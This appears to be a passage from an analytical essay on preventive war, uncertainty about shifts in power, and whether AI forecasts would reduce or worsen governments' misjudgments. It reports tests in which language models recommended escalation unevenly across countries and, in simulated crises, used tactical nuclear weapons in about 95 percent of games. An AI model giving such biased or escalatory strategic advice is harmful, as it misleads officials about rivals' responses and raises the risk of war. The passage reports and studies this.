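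If these two possibilities are independent, the best peace is also worth 40 on average, and the declining state has no reason to attack. If the rival's certain victory always coincides with the harmless war, peace is worth either nothing or 70, an average of 35. The declining state then prefers war, even though the average shift and average destruction are the same. A government that had one office estimate the shift and another estimate the damage could miss this difference.

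The chance to learn more, by contrast, favors waiting. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and the declining state puts the chance of a decisive shift at 25 percent, just above the limit in the table. Attacking now is worth 45 and the best peace is worth 43.75. But suppose the state can wait a year, find out whether the danger is real, and, if it is, attack with a 45 percent chance of winning. That attack would be worth 40.5. If the danger isn't real, the best peace is worth 55. Waiting is worth about 51 on average, compared with 45 for attacking at once.

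This qualifies Kreps's argument. Uncertainty can give a government reason to wait if it expects to learn the truth while it can still act. But it is dangerous if the government fears that it will find out too late, for example because its rival's progress takes place in software that nobody outside can see. Transparency could ensure that evidence arrives before the opportunity to attack disappears.

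Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give transparency an even larger role. In their theory, a state can choose whether to make the military investments that would shift the balance of power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rival that could see those investments fully would deter them by threatening to attack before they paid off. War therefore requires the rival to be uncertain about what the state is doing. A state that wants to change the balance has reason to hide its efforts, and its rival may attack because it suspects a secret programme, even when none exists, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

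In the table's third row, a government would no longer have reason to attack if inspections lowered its suspicion from 25 to 15 percent. But Debs and Monteiro's argument applies less well to AI than to a purely military programme, because a rising state that also wants the economic benefits may not give in to threats. Its rival could then foresee the shift in power and still have reason to fight.

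### Whether AI advice would sharpen the estimates

Governments might use AI to reduce this uncertainty. Kreps imagines leaders using AGI to simulate a crisis and forecast how others might react, for instance by tracing the effects of a blockade or the economic cost of sanctions. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on ways to test and compare them. Kreps argues that if rivals then received similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread one another.

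Similar forecasts could help two states avoid war even if the forecasts were wrong. In the earlier example, both states expected a 60 percent chance of winning, and each demanded 54 out of 100. If both believed a forecast that gave one of them 60 percent and the other 40, they would demand 54 and 36, which leaves 10 to share. They could then make peace even if their true chances were equal.

Shared forecasts would not solve a commitment problem, and accurate ones could reveal a reason to attack. Some governments have probably stayed at peace because they did not notice how quickly a rival was catching up. AI that detected such shifts earlier would make more compensation possible but also make more preventive wars look rational.

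Accurate forecasts of war may be impossible. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because many factors matter and there are few historical examples. Even if all 104 interstate wars in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count were comparable, an estimate of the odds based on them would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way. That is almost as large as the largest shift in power that peace can survive when war destroys a tenth. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war.

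Tests of language models suggest that their advice could also be biased. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave seven models hundreds of foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. American and Chinese officials who consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore receive different advice.

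In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. Models may behave differently when advising a president than when playing a game, and a president can ignore their advice. But an adviser that treats limited nuclear use as an ordinary move would give its government a poor idea of how a rival would respond to a small attack.

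Even a small bias could reverse a decision. If the true shift is 9 points and the limit is 11, a system that overstates the shift by 3 points would recommend an attack the theory does not justify. Officials might not notice, because the system would still be right about most other things. Kreps accepts that AI could amplify leaders' misconceptions if they treated its answers as neutral truth. She wants armed forces to test how these systems fail before relying on them.

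*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, describes how AI could either strengthen or threaten a state's ability to understand its strategic environment. Which it does may depend on what the government is trying to predict. A government can learn how far to trust an AI system's forecasts about troop movements or a rival's next AI model by checking thousands of them against what later happens, but it cannot do this for a forecast that a preventive war would stay small.
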